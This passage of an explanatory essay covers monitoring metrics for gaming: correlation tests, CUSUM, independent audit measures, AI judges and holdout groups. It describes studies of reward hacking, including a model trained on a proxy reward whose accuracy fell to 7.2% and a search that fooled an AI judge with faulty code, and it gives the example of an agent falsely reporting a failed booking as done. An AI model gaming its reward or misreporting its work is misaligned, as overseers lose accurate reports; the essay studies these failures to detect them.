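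The notification service can avoid much of this trouble. If its engineers pick visits from 20 candidate metrics because visits correlated best with satisfaction last spring, they should measure the correlation again on new data before they start tuning, and use that second figure as the baseline.

### How many outcomes the test needs

Sample correlations are awkward to compare directly because their spread depends on the true correlation. The statistician Ronald Fisher's transformation largely solves this. It converts a correlation *r* to

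*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

which is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of pairs. The difference between two independent periods with *n* pairs each has a standard error of √(2/(*n* − 3)).

Suppose the owners want to detect a fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The transformed values are 0.693 and 0.424, a difference of 0.269. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Together they require the difference to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), so

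*n* = 3 + 2 × (2.80/0.269)² ≈ 219 pairs in each period.

| Fall in correlation | Pairs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 219 |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 762 |
| 0.3 to 0.1 | 362 |

A pair is complete only when the user's satisfaction score arrives, so recording more visits doesn't enlarge the sample. If one user in ten answers the survey, the owners must ask about 2,190 people in each period, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent and that both quantities are roughly normal. Visit counts are usually lopsided, with a few very heavy users, so the owners will probably need more than 219 pairs.

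Organisations with few measured outcomes can detect only a very large drop in the correlation between metric and outcome. With one metric-outcome pair for each of the 16 centres in the JTPA evaluation, the correlation would have to fall from 0.6 to about −0.4 before the test had 80% power. A result of "no significant change" from so few pairs is almost no evidence that the metric still tracks the outcome.

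### Watching the correlation as the system runs

In AI training, a program can often score both the metric and the outcome for every answer, so researchers can continuously recalculate the correlation between them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether its answer was correct. They also recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and tracked the correlation between this and the proxy reward over a moving window of 128 answers.

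Over about 15,000 answers, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. By then the model usually wrote until it hit its length limit, and only 10.9% of its responses contained a properly formatted answer. The rolling correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02.

The metric in this result never tracked the outcome well, so the result is not an example of a metric that stopped tracking it. Sahoo and Shenk expect a healthy metric to have a correlation close to 1, and this one started near zero. The window is also small, at 128 pairs. With that many pairs and no true relationship, 95% of sample correlations fall between about −0.17 and 0.17, so the plotted correlation will fluctuate even when the true relationship stays the same.

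Their other measure shows why the baseline matters. It compares gains in the proxy with gains in the true reward, using the first 10% of training to establish how the two normally move together. But that period already included the problem the measure was meant to detect, since accuracy on a set of 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476.

A baseline should be measured before optimisation begins and then stay fixed. Suppose the notification service makes ten releases, each of which lowers the correlation by 0.02, taking it from 0.60 to 0.40. If the engineers compare each release with the one before, they need about 16,700 pairs per release to detect a single step, and they will probably approve all ten. If they compare every release with the same reference set of users from before tuning, the fall accumulates until it is large enough to detect. When the reference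 set is large enough to make error in the baseline negligible, detecting the fall from 0.60 to 0.40 takes only about 111 new pairs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses similar advice, "Watch the relationship, not the rising score," as the heading of a section on metric gaming.

If the owners test a new batch of pairs every week at the 5% level, a metric that still tracks the outcome will set off a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, handles repeated checks better because it adds up small shortfalls over time and ignores most isolated bad weeks.

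Say 17 new pairs arrive each week. The owners transform the week's correlation, subtract it from the baseline value of 0.693 and divide by the standard error, 0.27. The result, *x*, averages zero while the correlation is still 0.6 and about 1 after it falls to 0.4. They then update a running total,

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.5),

and investigate when *S* passes a threshold. Subtracting 0.5 each week pulls the total toward zero when nothing is wrong and lets it climb after a real fall. Shortfalls of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.8 in the first three weeks would give totals of 0.7, 0.5 and 1.8.

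| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 years | 6 weeks |
| 4 | about 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 5 | about 18 years | 10 weeks |

These are approximate averages for normally distributed data. A higher threshold produces far fewer false alarms and adds only a modest delay, so a threshold of 4 or 5 makes sense for most services. An owner who expects a degraded metric to do serious damage within weeks might prefer 3. In every case the delay starts when the outcomes begin to arrive. Satisfaction scores for the notification service take 180 days to arrive, so the test would detect the fall about eight months after it happened.

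### Why the correlation can mislead

The correlation depends on how much people vary. Suppose the service caps the number of alerts, which halves the standard deviation of visits, while each visit remains as informative as before. If *u* is the new standard deviation divided by the old one, the correlation becomes

*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.35, a larger drop than the one the owners were worried about. The covariance also falls, from 12 to 3, so restricted range causes a false alarm on both criteria.

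The slope, the number of points satisfaction rises with each additional visit, helps separate the two cases. It equals the covariance of visits and satisfaction divided by the variance of visits. The slope is still 3 after the cap, but it drops from 3 to 1.3 in the earlier example, where a new rule drew worthless extra visits. Sloof and van Praag repeated their test with the slope and reached the same conclusion about distortion.

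Drift can also change the correlation between the metric and the outcome, and a fixed baseline doesn't protect against this. In one of Sloof and van Praag's comparisons, the covariance roughly quadrupled among control companies, none of which had adopted the metric. A service that measured only itself might have attributed a change that large to its own decisions. A service can avoid this mistake by measuring the same relationship among people who still get the old version.

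The test detects gaming only to the extent that some people or places do more of it than others. If hidden sender names add exactly 0.2 visits for every user, the correlation, covariance and slope all stay the same. The same would be true if every training centre inflated its employment rate by 11 points.

Some gaming raises the outcome measure along with the metric. A transport allowance that keeps a trainee in a job until the third month raises both the employment figure and earnings in those months. If the evaluators use earnings over the first half-year as their outcome, the metric and the outcome will agree as well as before, or better. They would need to follow trainees for longer to find out whether the gain lasted.

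The owners also need to know whether the metric and the outcome respond to people's actions in the same way, which the test doesn't measure. Sloof and van Praag cite the economist George Baker's argument that this is what matters, not the association between the levels of the two. The notification service's engineers choose between rules rather than between users, and a rule can add visits without adding the interest that makes frequent visitors satisfied.

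Testing that directly would take about 219 rules per period, each with an estimated effect on satisfaction after 180 days, and errors in those estimates would obscure the correlation further. Few services could run such a test. The correlation across users is a substitute that is easier to measure, and a fall in it is a good reason to examine which alerts are bringing people to the service.

### Ranking likely gamers without knowing the outcome

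Sometimes nobody can observe the truth, but many people or organisations report the same kind of metric. For example, the US government pays private health insurers more for enrollees with more diagnoses. Some insurers report unwarranted diagnoses, which costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) proposes a way to decide whom to audit first.

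They assume that each insurer *p* picks the reported diagnosis rate *d* that maximises

*R*(*d*) − λₚ*c*(*d* − *d*\*ₚ),

where *R* is the payment, *d*\*ₚ is the true rate among its enrollees and *c* is the cost of exaggerating. The number λₚ describes how reluctant the insurer is to game, and a low value means that it games readily. Nobody knows the true rate, so nobody can calculate λₚ. Comparing reported rates doesn't work either. In the paper's example, one insurer has a true rate of 5% and reports 10%, while a more honest one has sicker enrollees, a true rate of 12%, and reports about 14%. The honest insurer looks worse.

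Chang and colleagues prove that the ranking can still be recovered by comparing what two insurers would report for the same people. If the second insurer would have reported fewer diagnoses for the first insurer's enrollees than the first did, the second is less inclined to game. Analysts can estimate what it would have reported from records of similar enrollees at both insurers, much as they would estimate the effect of a medical treatment.

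In simulated data with 20 insurers whose enrollees differed considerably, the best version of the method found 86% of the five worst offenders within seven audits. A standard technique that looks for unusual records found 52%. Ranking insurers by their reported rates did worse than choosing at random when enrollees differed most between insurers. The method's advantage disappeared when enrollees were alike across insurers.

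The evidence from real data is limited. Chang and colleagues ranked US states by diabetes diagnoses among 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance system for older Americans, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the share of for-profit providers in one type of outpatient therapy. That fits the suspicion that for-profit providers exaggerate more, but a few of the 104 correlations would be that large by chance.

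The method also treats every difference between similar enrollees as gaming. An insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would rank as an offender, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The notification service could use the same approach on page owners, estimating how many alerts each would have triggered with another owner's announcements and followers. This would produce a ranking even if no page owner were gaming the metric, so the service would have to audit the top-ranked owners by reading their posts before it penalised anyone.

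## What makes an outcome measure independent

Comparing visits with satisfaction works only if the satisfaction scores are sound, and tuning can distort them just as it distorts visits. Owners can protect themselves with an audit measure, a second measurement of the outcome that nobody tunes the system on. Keeping it out of tuning is one of four conditions for independence:

1. The measure is not an input to tuning.
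2. The people or systems it judges do not produce it.
3. It does not share the metric's errors.
4. The people or systems it judges cannot predict its content or timing.

### Applying the conditions to a survey

Suppose the notification service surveys a sample of users about their satisfaction 180 days after a new rule starts. The survey becomes an input to tuning if engineers add its scores to the quantity the system tries to increase. It also becomes an input if managers read the results every month and keep only the rules that scored well, even though no software uses the scores. The survey then gradually loses its value as managers keep reusing it.

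If the notification system chose who got the survey, or when, it would influence its own results. Job-training centres did something similar when they chose which day to close a case. A separate team should draw the survey sample from everyone who was using the service on day 1, because a list of current accounts would leave out the people who quit in annoyance.

Shared errors are easier to overlook. Suppose the owners decide that surveys cost too much and count visits in the sixth month instead. Nobody tunes the system on that count, but an alert with a hidden name prompts empty visits in the sixth month just as it does in the first week. Both counts therefore rise, and the owners take the agreement as confirmation.

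The damage is easy to calculate in a simple case. Say the metric wrongly passes a fraction *p* of harmful rules, the audit measure wrongly passes the same fraction, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Of the harmful rules that get past the metric, the audit measure then misses

*p* + ρ(1 − *p*).

If a metric and an audit measure each miss 10% of harmful rules, the share of the metric's misses that the audit measure also misses depends on how correlated their mistakes are. It is 10% if the mistakes are unrelated, 55% if the correlation is 0.5, and 100% if the mistakes are identical. So an audit measure that catches 90% of harmful rules overall can be worthless as a check on a particular metric.

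People who gain from a good result can prepare for a measurement they can predict. If the survey always arrives on day 180, a team whose bonus depends on it can send everyone a discount on day 178. Case managers in the job-training programme did much the same when they helped trainees keep their jobs until the third month. The service could make such preparation harder by sending the survey on a random day between 150 and 210 and drawing the questions from a larger set.

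### Texas and the national test

American schools have used a metric and an audit measure side by side for decades. Texas introduced its statewide test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), in 1990 and had it fully in place by 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions after each round and wrote new ones, but the format and content changed little from year to year.

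The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, carries no rewards or penalties for pupils or teachers. Trained consultants rather than classroom teachers give the test, although some who gave it to the state-level samples may have worked for the local district. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, which makes the test hard to rehearse for. Schools can predict when NAEP will take place, but that matters less because they have little reason to prepare.

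*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on NAEP and TAAS in standard deviations, which puts them on a common scale. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' NAEP reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. Their TAAS reading scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the group. For comparison, smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25.

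The choice of test also determined whether Texas seemed to be reducing inequality. On NAEP, the score gap between white and Black pupils was large and grew slightly. On TAAS it shrank, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the NAEP gap.

Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth graders' NAEP maths scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. Another study from RAND, which also published Klein and colleagues' work, covered seven NAEP tests in 44 states from 1990 to 1996. Texas ranked near the top in maths when the researchers compared pupils from similar backgrounds (Education Week, 2000). Texas pupils could have been learning more than before while TAAS exaggerated how much more, so the two RAND studies are compatible, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described them as seemingly contradictory.

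Other tests also failed to match the TAAS gains. *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* (Haney, 2000) reports that the share of students passing all three TAAS graduation tests rose by 20% between 1994 and 1997, while the share passing all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This is weaker evidence than NAEP, because the mix of students who take a college-readiness test can change from year to year.

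Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. They then correlated the schools' average scores.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|
| Any two of the outside tests | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.85 |
| TAAS maths and the outside maths test | 0.02 |

Checking the schools' TAAS maths scores against their TAAS reading scores would have shown excellent agreement, although neither had much to do with how the schools did on the other tests. Shared errors would produce this pattern. However, the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and with so few of them a true correlation of 0.4 could easily show up as 0.02. Among individual pupils, the two maths tests correlated at 0.46.

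### When the audit measure changes

Kentucky teachers doubted the early gains on the state's high-stakes test, attributing them much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*). The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) should have been able to show whether pupils were improving, but the mix of pupils taking it had changed.

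Kentucky's average fourth-grade NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. The gain of 5.9 points had a standard error of 2.1, so chance was an unlikely explanation. But Lauress Wise found that the proportion of pupils excluded from the average because of disabilities or limited English also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. Excluding weak readers raises the average even if no one reads better. If the additional 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, for instance, excluding them would account for 2 of the 5.9 points.

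Wise used the state's own test, which all fourth graders took, to estimate the effect of the exclusions. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, the gain was about as large as first reported and still statistically significant. The state test was useful here despite the doubts about its gains, because inflated scores can still help show how one pupil compares with another.

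### How far the trends differ across the country

Texas was an extreme case, but scores on state tests have risen faster than NAEP scores elsewhere too. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob 2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. Across four states in the 1990s, state scores rose by 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in a typical two-year period. Andrew Ho found the same average gap across 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

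*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, August 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It matches two-year changes on NAEP with changes on state tests between 2009 and 2024, in reading and maths for fourth and eighth graders. It excludes the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022 and any period in which a state changed its test, leaving 628 pairs. State scores rose by an average of 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. From 2015 on, state scores rose by 0.029 while NAEP scores fell by 0.018.

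A difference of 0.05 every two years would add up to 0.25 in a decade, as much as the effect of small classes in Tennessee. States change their tests so often that the difference rarely builds up for that long under a single test. Only 64% of the two-year comparisons that reardon and colleagues considered had a stable state test.

State tests are still informative, because states that improve more on their own tests tend to improve more on NAEP, with an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 after accounting for measurement error. The average difference between gains on the two tests is consistent with score inflation, but also with schools teaching what their state tests cover, and Reardon and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

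NAEP is also noisy, since it typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject. Only 45% of the variation between states in two-year NAEP changes reflects real differences, and the rest is sampling error. For state tests the share is 49% to 61%, and the rest is mostly error in matching one year's test to the next. Together, these errors could make a single state's NAEP and state-test trends in one grade and subject differ by about 0.15 over two years by chance alone. The average difference of 0.05 is well established across the country but too small to detect in one such comparison. A low-stakes audit measure can meet all four conditions and still be too imprecise to judge a particular change.

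### Objections to the comparison

TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP follows a national framework, so good teaching of the Texas curriculum should raise TAAS scores more. Jacob used pupils' answers to individual questions to test whether this explained the larger TAAS gains. Differences in skills and question format explained them for fourth graders but not for eighth graders. Whether the fourth graders were better off still depends on what Texas wanted them to learn. If it wanted exactly the skills on its test, the gains were real, but if it wanted pupils who could read and calculate in unfamiliar settings, many of the gains were too narrow to help.

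Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* that matching a test to the curriculum doesn't prevent score inflation either. He advises policymakers to add other protections, including multiple measures, attainable targets and some role for professional judgment.

Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort should reduce NAEP scores by a similar amount each year, so it wouldn't affect the gains. This assumes that effort stayed constant. But effort would have had to fall a lot to explain the difference in fourth-grade reading, lowering Texas pupils' NAEP scores by at least 0.16 standard deviations more in 1998 than in 1994.

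The sharpest dispute is about what causes score inflation. Phelps (2017), in *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, agrees that it is real and common but blames lax security, not high stakes. He relies on studies from the 1980s by John Cannell, a physician who found that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above average. With one exception, Phelps writes, those tests had no stakes. Schools reused forms year after year, and teachers could study them beforehand. Phelps contrasts these tests with Chile's university admission test, which has high stakes but, he says, has never shown inflation. The agency that develops it hires and trains 25,000 people to supervise it, and the questions are completely different each year.

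The Texas results can't settle this argument because TAAS differed from NAEP in its high stakes, its predictable questions and its use of teachers to test their own pupils, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Phelps says that thousands of secure high-stakes tests show no score inflation, but his review gives no figures to support this.

For an evaluation loop, the important question is whether security alone would protect a measure that people have a strong reason to raise. Phelps quotes an example from Koretz of a state test whose writers always happened to use regular polygons. Teachers who notice this can skip irregular polygons without seeing any questions in advance. Phelps replies that good question writers are not so predictable. He may be right, but a long-running automated search will try far more patterns than a teacher would. Owners would be wise to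 keep their audit measure secure and attach no rewards to it.

### Errors that an AI judge shares with the metric

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to score another model's work. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, by Idil Gozel (September 2026), describes a search aimed at raising such a score. The tasks were small programming problems, so hidden tests could check whether each program worked.

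A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote candidate programs in batches of eight. Each candidate's score was the average of the share of visible tests it passed and a rating from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The search kept the two highest-scoring candidates as starting points for the next batch, and it ran for 12 rounds, producing 96 candidates. A separate set of hidden tests measured correctness, and the search never received those results. Gozel counted a candidate as gaming the score if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

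One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The ranges 1–2 and 2–3 should become 1–3, but 1–2 and 3–4 should stay separate. The winning program merged both pairs. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Scores in the final round averaged 0.97 in one run and 0.96 in the other, but the candidates passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks.

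Every candidate passed every visible test, because none included a case where the correct and faulty programs gave different answers. The judge's written explanation quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect rating. Adding the judge to the visible tests therefore gave no protection against this error.

On a second task, reading durations written as text, 37 candidates in one run and 41 in the other gamed the score, but both runs ended with correct programs. On the other two tasks, the model wrote correct code from the start and no gap appeared.

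Gozel then tried a known defence, in which the judge solves the problem itself before seeing any candidates and accepts only those that match its own solution. In earlier work by Zhou, a judge using this defence accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the judge reasoned step by step with the candidate already in view. Gozel examined 24 relevant default configurations from eight widely used evaluation tools, and none of them uses this defence.

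| Task | Gaming candidates, ordinary judge | Gaming candidates, judge solves first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

The defence worsened results on the durations task because the judge's own solution was wrong. Candidates now scored well by matching that solution, so the search could settle on its mistake. In one run, the final candidates had an average score of 0.99 but passed two-thirds of the hidden checks, exactly the same share as the judge's solution. The other run largely recovered.

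A more powerful judge is not necessarily more independent. When Gozel asked each judge to solve the range-merging problem three times, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only once, and its answers contained versions of the same mistake. The smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times. When Haiku served as the ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 candidates gamed the score, and the run ended with correct programs. In their medical experiment, Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge to audit a cheaper one, but such an audit works only on questions where the stronger judge doesn't make the cheaper one's mistakes. Owners can check this beforehand by giving the stronger judge problems with known answers, which cost Gozel about 15 pence for Opus.

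The experiment is small, with four tasks, one model to write the programs, and judges from a single model family. The rule Gozel had set for choosing tasks excluded all four, but she ran them anyway and reported this. She is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Two of the hidden checks tested for requirements that were not in the tasks, although removing these checks did not change any of the counts of gaming candidates. The result on merging ranges is still a convincing demonstration, because anyone can see that the winning program is wrong.

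Owners of an agent that acts in the world can reduce shared errors by checking what happened instead of reading the agent's account. For example, an agent may write a convincing report that it has booked a flight when the booking failed. A judge that reads the conversation may accept the report, but the result of a query to the booking database would not depend on how well the agent writes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used such database checks to improve a judge's instructions. The share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, but the difference is only three cases, too few to show that the new instructions work better.

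### Correcting a cheap measurement with a small sample

Trustworthy measurements are often too expensive to collect for everyone. A cheap measurement with errors can still help if the owners know how it relates to a better one. For example, reardon and colleagues predict a state's NAEP change by taking the average NAEP change and adding about a quarter of the difference between the state's gain on its own test and the average gain on state tests. For a state whose own scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations, the predicted NAEP gain is only about 0.01. The typical error of this prediction is 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the NAEP result itself, and combining the two reduces it to 0.027.

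*Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to estimates such as an average. Survey statisticians have long used a close relative called the difference estimator. The owners take the cheap measurement *f* for a large number of cases, *N*, and the trustworthy measurement *y* for a small random sample of *n* cases that also have the cheap one. The estimate of the true average is

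(average of *f* over the *N* cases) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* cases).

The second term estimates how far the cheap measurement is off, on average, and corrects for it. The standard error is approximately

√[Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*].

When *N* is very large, precision depends almost entirely on how much *y* − *f* varies. The proxy measurement *f* can be badly biased without harming the estimate, as long as its errors are consistent.

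Suppose the notification service has a model that classifies 100,000 users as satisfied or not from their behavior in the app, and it classifies 70% as satisfied. Interviewers then speak to 400 of these users, chosen at random. The model had classified 284 of them as satisfied, but the interviewers find that only 248 are. The model wrongly counted 38 people as satisfied and 2 as dissatisfied, so the average correction is −36/400, or −9 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 61%.

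The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 64%. The interviews alone would give 62%, with an interval from about 57% to 67%. The service would need roughly 1,000 interviews to get the same precision without the model.

If the model were poor, *y* − *f* could vary more than *y*, and using the model would make the estimate less precise. A later version of the method multiplies *f* by a weight λ in both terms and chooses λ from the data. A useless model gets a weight near zero, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the interviews.

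The correction is valid only for the system the owners measured it on. If the service starts tuning on the model's classifications, it will find alerts that make people look satisfied, and a 9-point bias might grow to 15. The owners would have to interview a new random sample after each important change. They would also need most of the people chosen to agree to an interview, since 400 volunteers are not a random sample.

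Comparing satisfaction under two rules takes many more interviews than estimating it under one. With 400 interviews for each rule and a model of the same quality, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, too large to detect a 2-point drop in the share of satisfied users.

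## Holdout groups and randomised exceptions

Most online experiments end long before the notification service's 180-day result arrives, and their control groups then get the new version too. To keep a comparison, the owners have to leave a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for at least 180 days.

### Three designs

| Design | What held-out users go without | What the comparison measures |
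|---|---|---|
| Single-feature holdback | One change that everyone else has | The lasting effect of that change |
| Cumulative holdback | Every change made in a fixed period | The combined effect of the period's changes |
| Permanent holdout | A feature or set of features, with no planned end | The total effect since the holdout began |

In a single-feature holdback, the notification service might launch a new rule for 95% of users and keep the other 5% on the old rule for six months. Both groups receive every other update, so the rule is the only systematic difference between them. The holdback ends when the owners have measured the rule's effect and give everyone the same rule.

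A cumulative holdback needs more coordination, because every team has to withhold its changes from the same people. Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluations*, a guide for users of the company's testing software, describes a quarterly schedule. Before the quarter starts, the company assigns a random percentage of users to a holdback group, and every experiment and launch excludes them. Around day 50 it draws a second group with no members in common, because tests that start then may run into the next quarter. On day 91 it gives half of the first group all the quarter's changes at once, and compares the two halves for about a month. On day 121 it dissolves the first group and everyone gets the changes. Teams shouldn't exempt a change because it looks minor, and they should record any infrastructure change they couldn't withhold.

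This final test measures only the first month of exposure to the changes. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the held-out group with everyone else over 12 months or more, measuring at intervals such as one, six and twelve months. Platforms would start a new held-out group each year and freeze its version of the product at the start. This design can detect slow effects, so it is the better choice for an outcome that takes 180 days.

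When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it left 1% of users on a chronological feed as a permanent holdout, according to Cunningham (2023) in *Ranking by Engagement*. Years later, those users were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day.

Few companies can keep an entire product frozen for that long. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* (2026) puts the typical holdout at 1 to 5% of users and notes that the old version eventually differs so much from the current one that the comparison is no longer useful. The company then releases the group and draws a new one. The new members have already had the earlier changes, so the new comparison measures only the effect of later ones.

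A holdout group provides a valid comparison but doesn't fix a bad metric. Moehring and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms compare the groups on at least retention, survey answers, and measures of harm or well-being.

### Facebook's minimal integrity holdout

Facebook ranked posts mainly by how likely a user was to click, comment on or otherwise engage with them, but it also used quality terms, which pushed down posts it judged to be poor. To measure their effect, it randomly assigned some users to a "minimal integrity holdout", where ranking used fewer of these terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results from a 2019 internal document and a later book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

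After one month, the users with fewer quality terms were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. The biggest effects came from removing the penalties on clickbait and on "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to display advertising. After two years, the same group was less active than other users.

A one-month test would have shown that the quality terms reduced activity, and a team with activity as its goal would have had good reason to remove them. A larger sample wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the one-month effect, which had the opposite sign from the effect Facebook cared about.

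Cunningham explains that engagement reflects how appealing a post looks at first, and that the most appealing posts are often the most disappointing. A person might click on ten misleading headlines in a month and only gradually lose the habit of coming back. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later fall, so it is hard to tell how much the quality terms helped. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the cases where such reversals are more common.

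### How many people to hold out

Suppose half of a service's users are still active after a year, and its owners want to detect a change of 0.5 percentage points. If the rest of the population is much larger than the holdout group, nearly all the sampling error comes from the holdout. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people to hold out is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/δ²,

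where *p* is the retention rate and δ is the change. With *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.005, this gives 7.84 × 0.25/0.000025, or about 78,000 people.

| Change in retention | People held out |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |
| 0.5 points | 78,400 |
| 0.25 points | 313,600 |

78,000 people is less than 1% of the users of a service with 10 million. A service with 100,000 users can't reliably detect a 0.5-point change, because even splitting its users in half would let it detect only changes of about 0.9 points or more.

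The number of people needed also depends on the test's design. Spotify's final test compares two halves of the held-out group with each other, so both halves add sampling error. Each half would need about 157,000 people, which makes the whole group four times as large as it would need to be if Spotify compared it with everyone else.

An outcome measured by survey also needs a larger holdout group. To detect a drop from 60% to 58% in satisfied users, the notification service needs about 4,700 answers from held-out users and many more from everyone else. If one person in ten answers, it has to hold out about 47,000 people.

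A holdout may need to include extra users from small groups. A representative sample of 78,000 contains only 780 of the heaviest 1% of users, too few to detect a change smaller than about 5 points among them. Moehring and colleagues therefore recommend oversampling the heaviest users and others at higher risk of harm, such as minors. Analysts then have to give these users less weight when calculating results for the whole service.

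### How the comparison can go wrong

The calculation assumes that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else, which is often false on a social service. For example, a feature might improve alerts about a friend's comments but work only if neither friend is in the holdout group. With 10% of users held out, people who have the feature get it for only 90% of their friendships on average. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) shows how to correct a small experiment for this dilution by dividing the estimated effect by the difference in exposure between the treatment and control groups. If the effect is proportional to exposure, a measured gain of 0.18 visits becomes 0.18/0.9, or 0.20.

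Interference (one person's treatment affecting another person's result) can also benefit the holdout group. If a new rule encourages most users to post more, their held-out friends will have more to read and may visit more often, which makes the rule look less effective than it is. Holding out whole communities or countries reduces this bias because most friends then have the same version, but it leaves the owners with far fewer independent units to compare.

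Facebook's result probably leaves out an effect of this kind. Clickbait publishers were responding to the penalties, which still applied to most users' feeds. If Facebook had removed the penalties for everyone, publishers would have had a reason to produce more clickbait, and better writers might have left. Cunningham and colleagues point out that long-running holdouts usually measure effects on the people who view posts and leave out the people who write them.

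The two versions can also affect each other through their training data. If the notification service trains its old model on everyone's taps, the model will learn that people open alerts with hidden names and may start to favor them. The new model may benefit from data on alerts that only the old rule sends, and get worse once the holdout ends. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a model trained on less data during the test may behave differently after launch, so keeping the data separate doesn't completely solve the problem.

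If engineers retrain the models for most users every week but forget the models for held-out users, the old version can become worse at predicting people's interests than it ever was, and the new one will seem to have improved. Some companies also set goals for their teams based on the difference between the holdout group and everyone else over 6 to 12 months. Those teams benefit if the holdout is neglected, so the comparison itself can be gamed. Moehring and colleagues recommend that an independent auditor examine both versions each year. The team running the notification service should decide at the outset what to freeze. It is normally fairer to keep last year's rule but retrain its prediction models on the usual schedule.

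People also leave, and a comparison of those who remain can favor the worse version. Suppose each group starts with 10,000 people.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the service after 180 days | 8,000 | 7,250 |
| Satisfied users | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Satisfied, as a share of those remaining | 75% | 80% |
| Satisfied, as a share of those assigned | 60% | 58% |

If a new rule drives away many dissatisfied people, those who stay will look happier on average. Dividing by everyone originally assigned to the group, including those who left, gives the right answer. New users also need to be randomly assigned when they join, or accounts in the holdout group will gradually become older than those in the rest of the service.

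### Results that nobody sees

A holdout group lets evaluators compare whole versions of a system, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the individual cases that the system turned away. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. Employers have it too. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), for instance, had no interview results for candidates whom an algorithm would have picked but the firm never interviewed.

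Testing a model on approved cases can be misleading because they aren't typical of all cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants misstate the algorithms' accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

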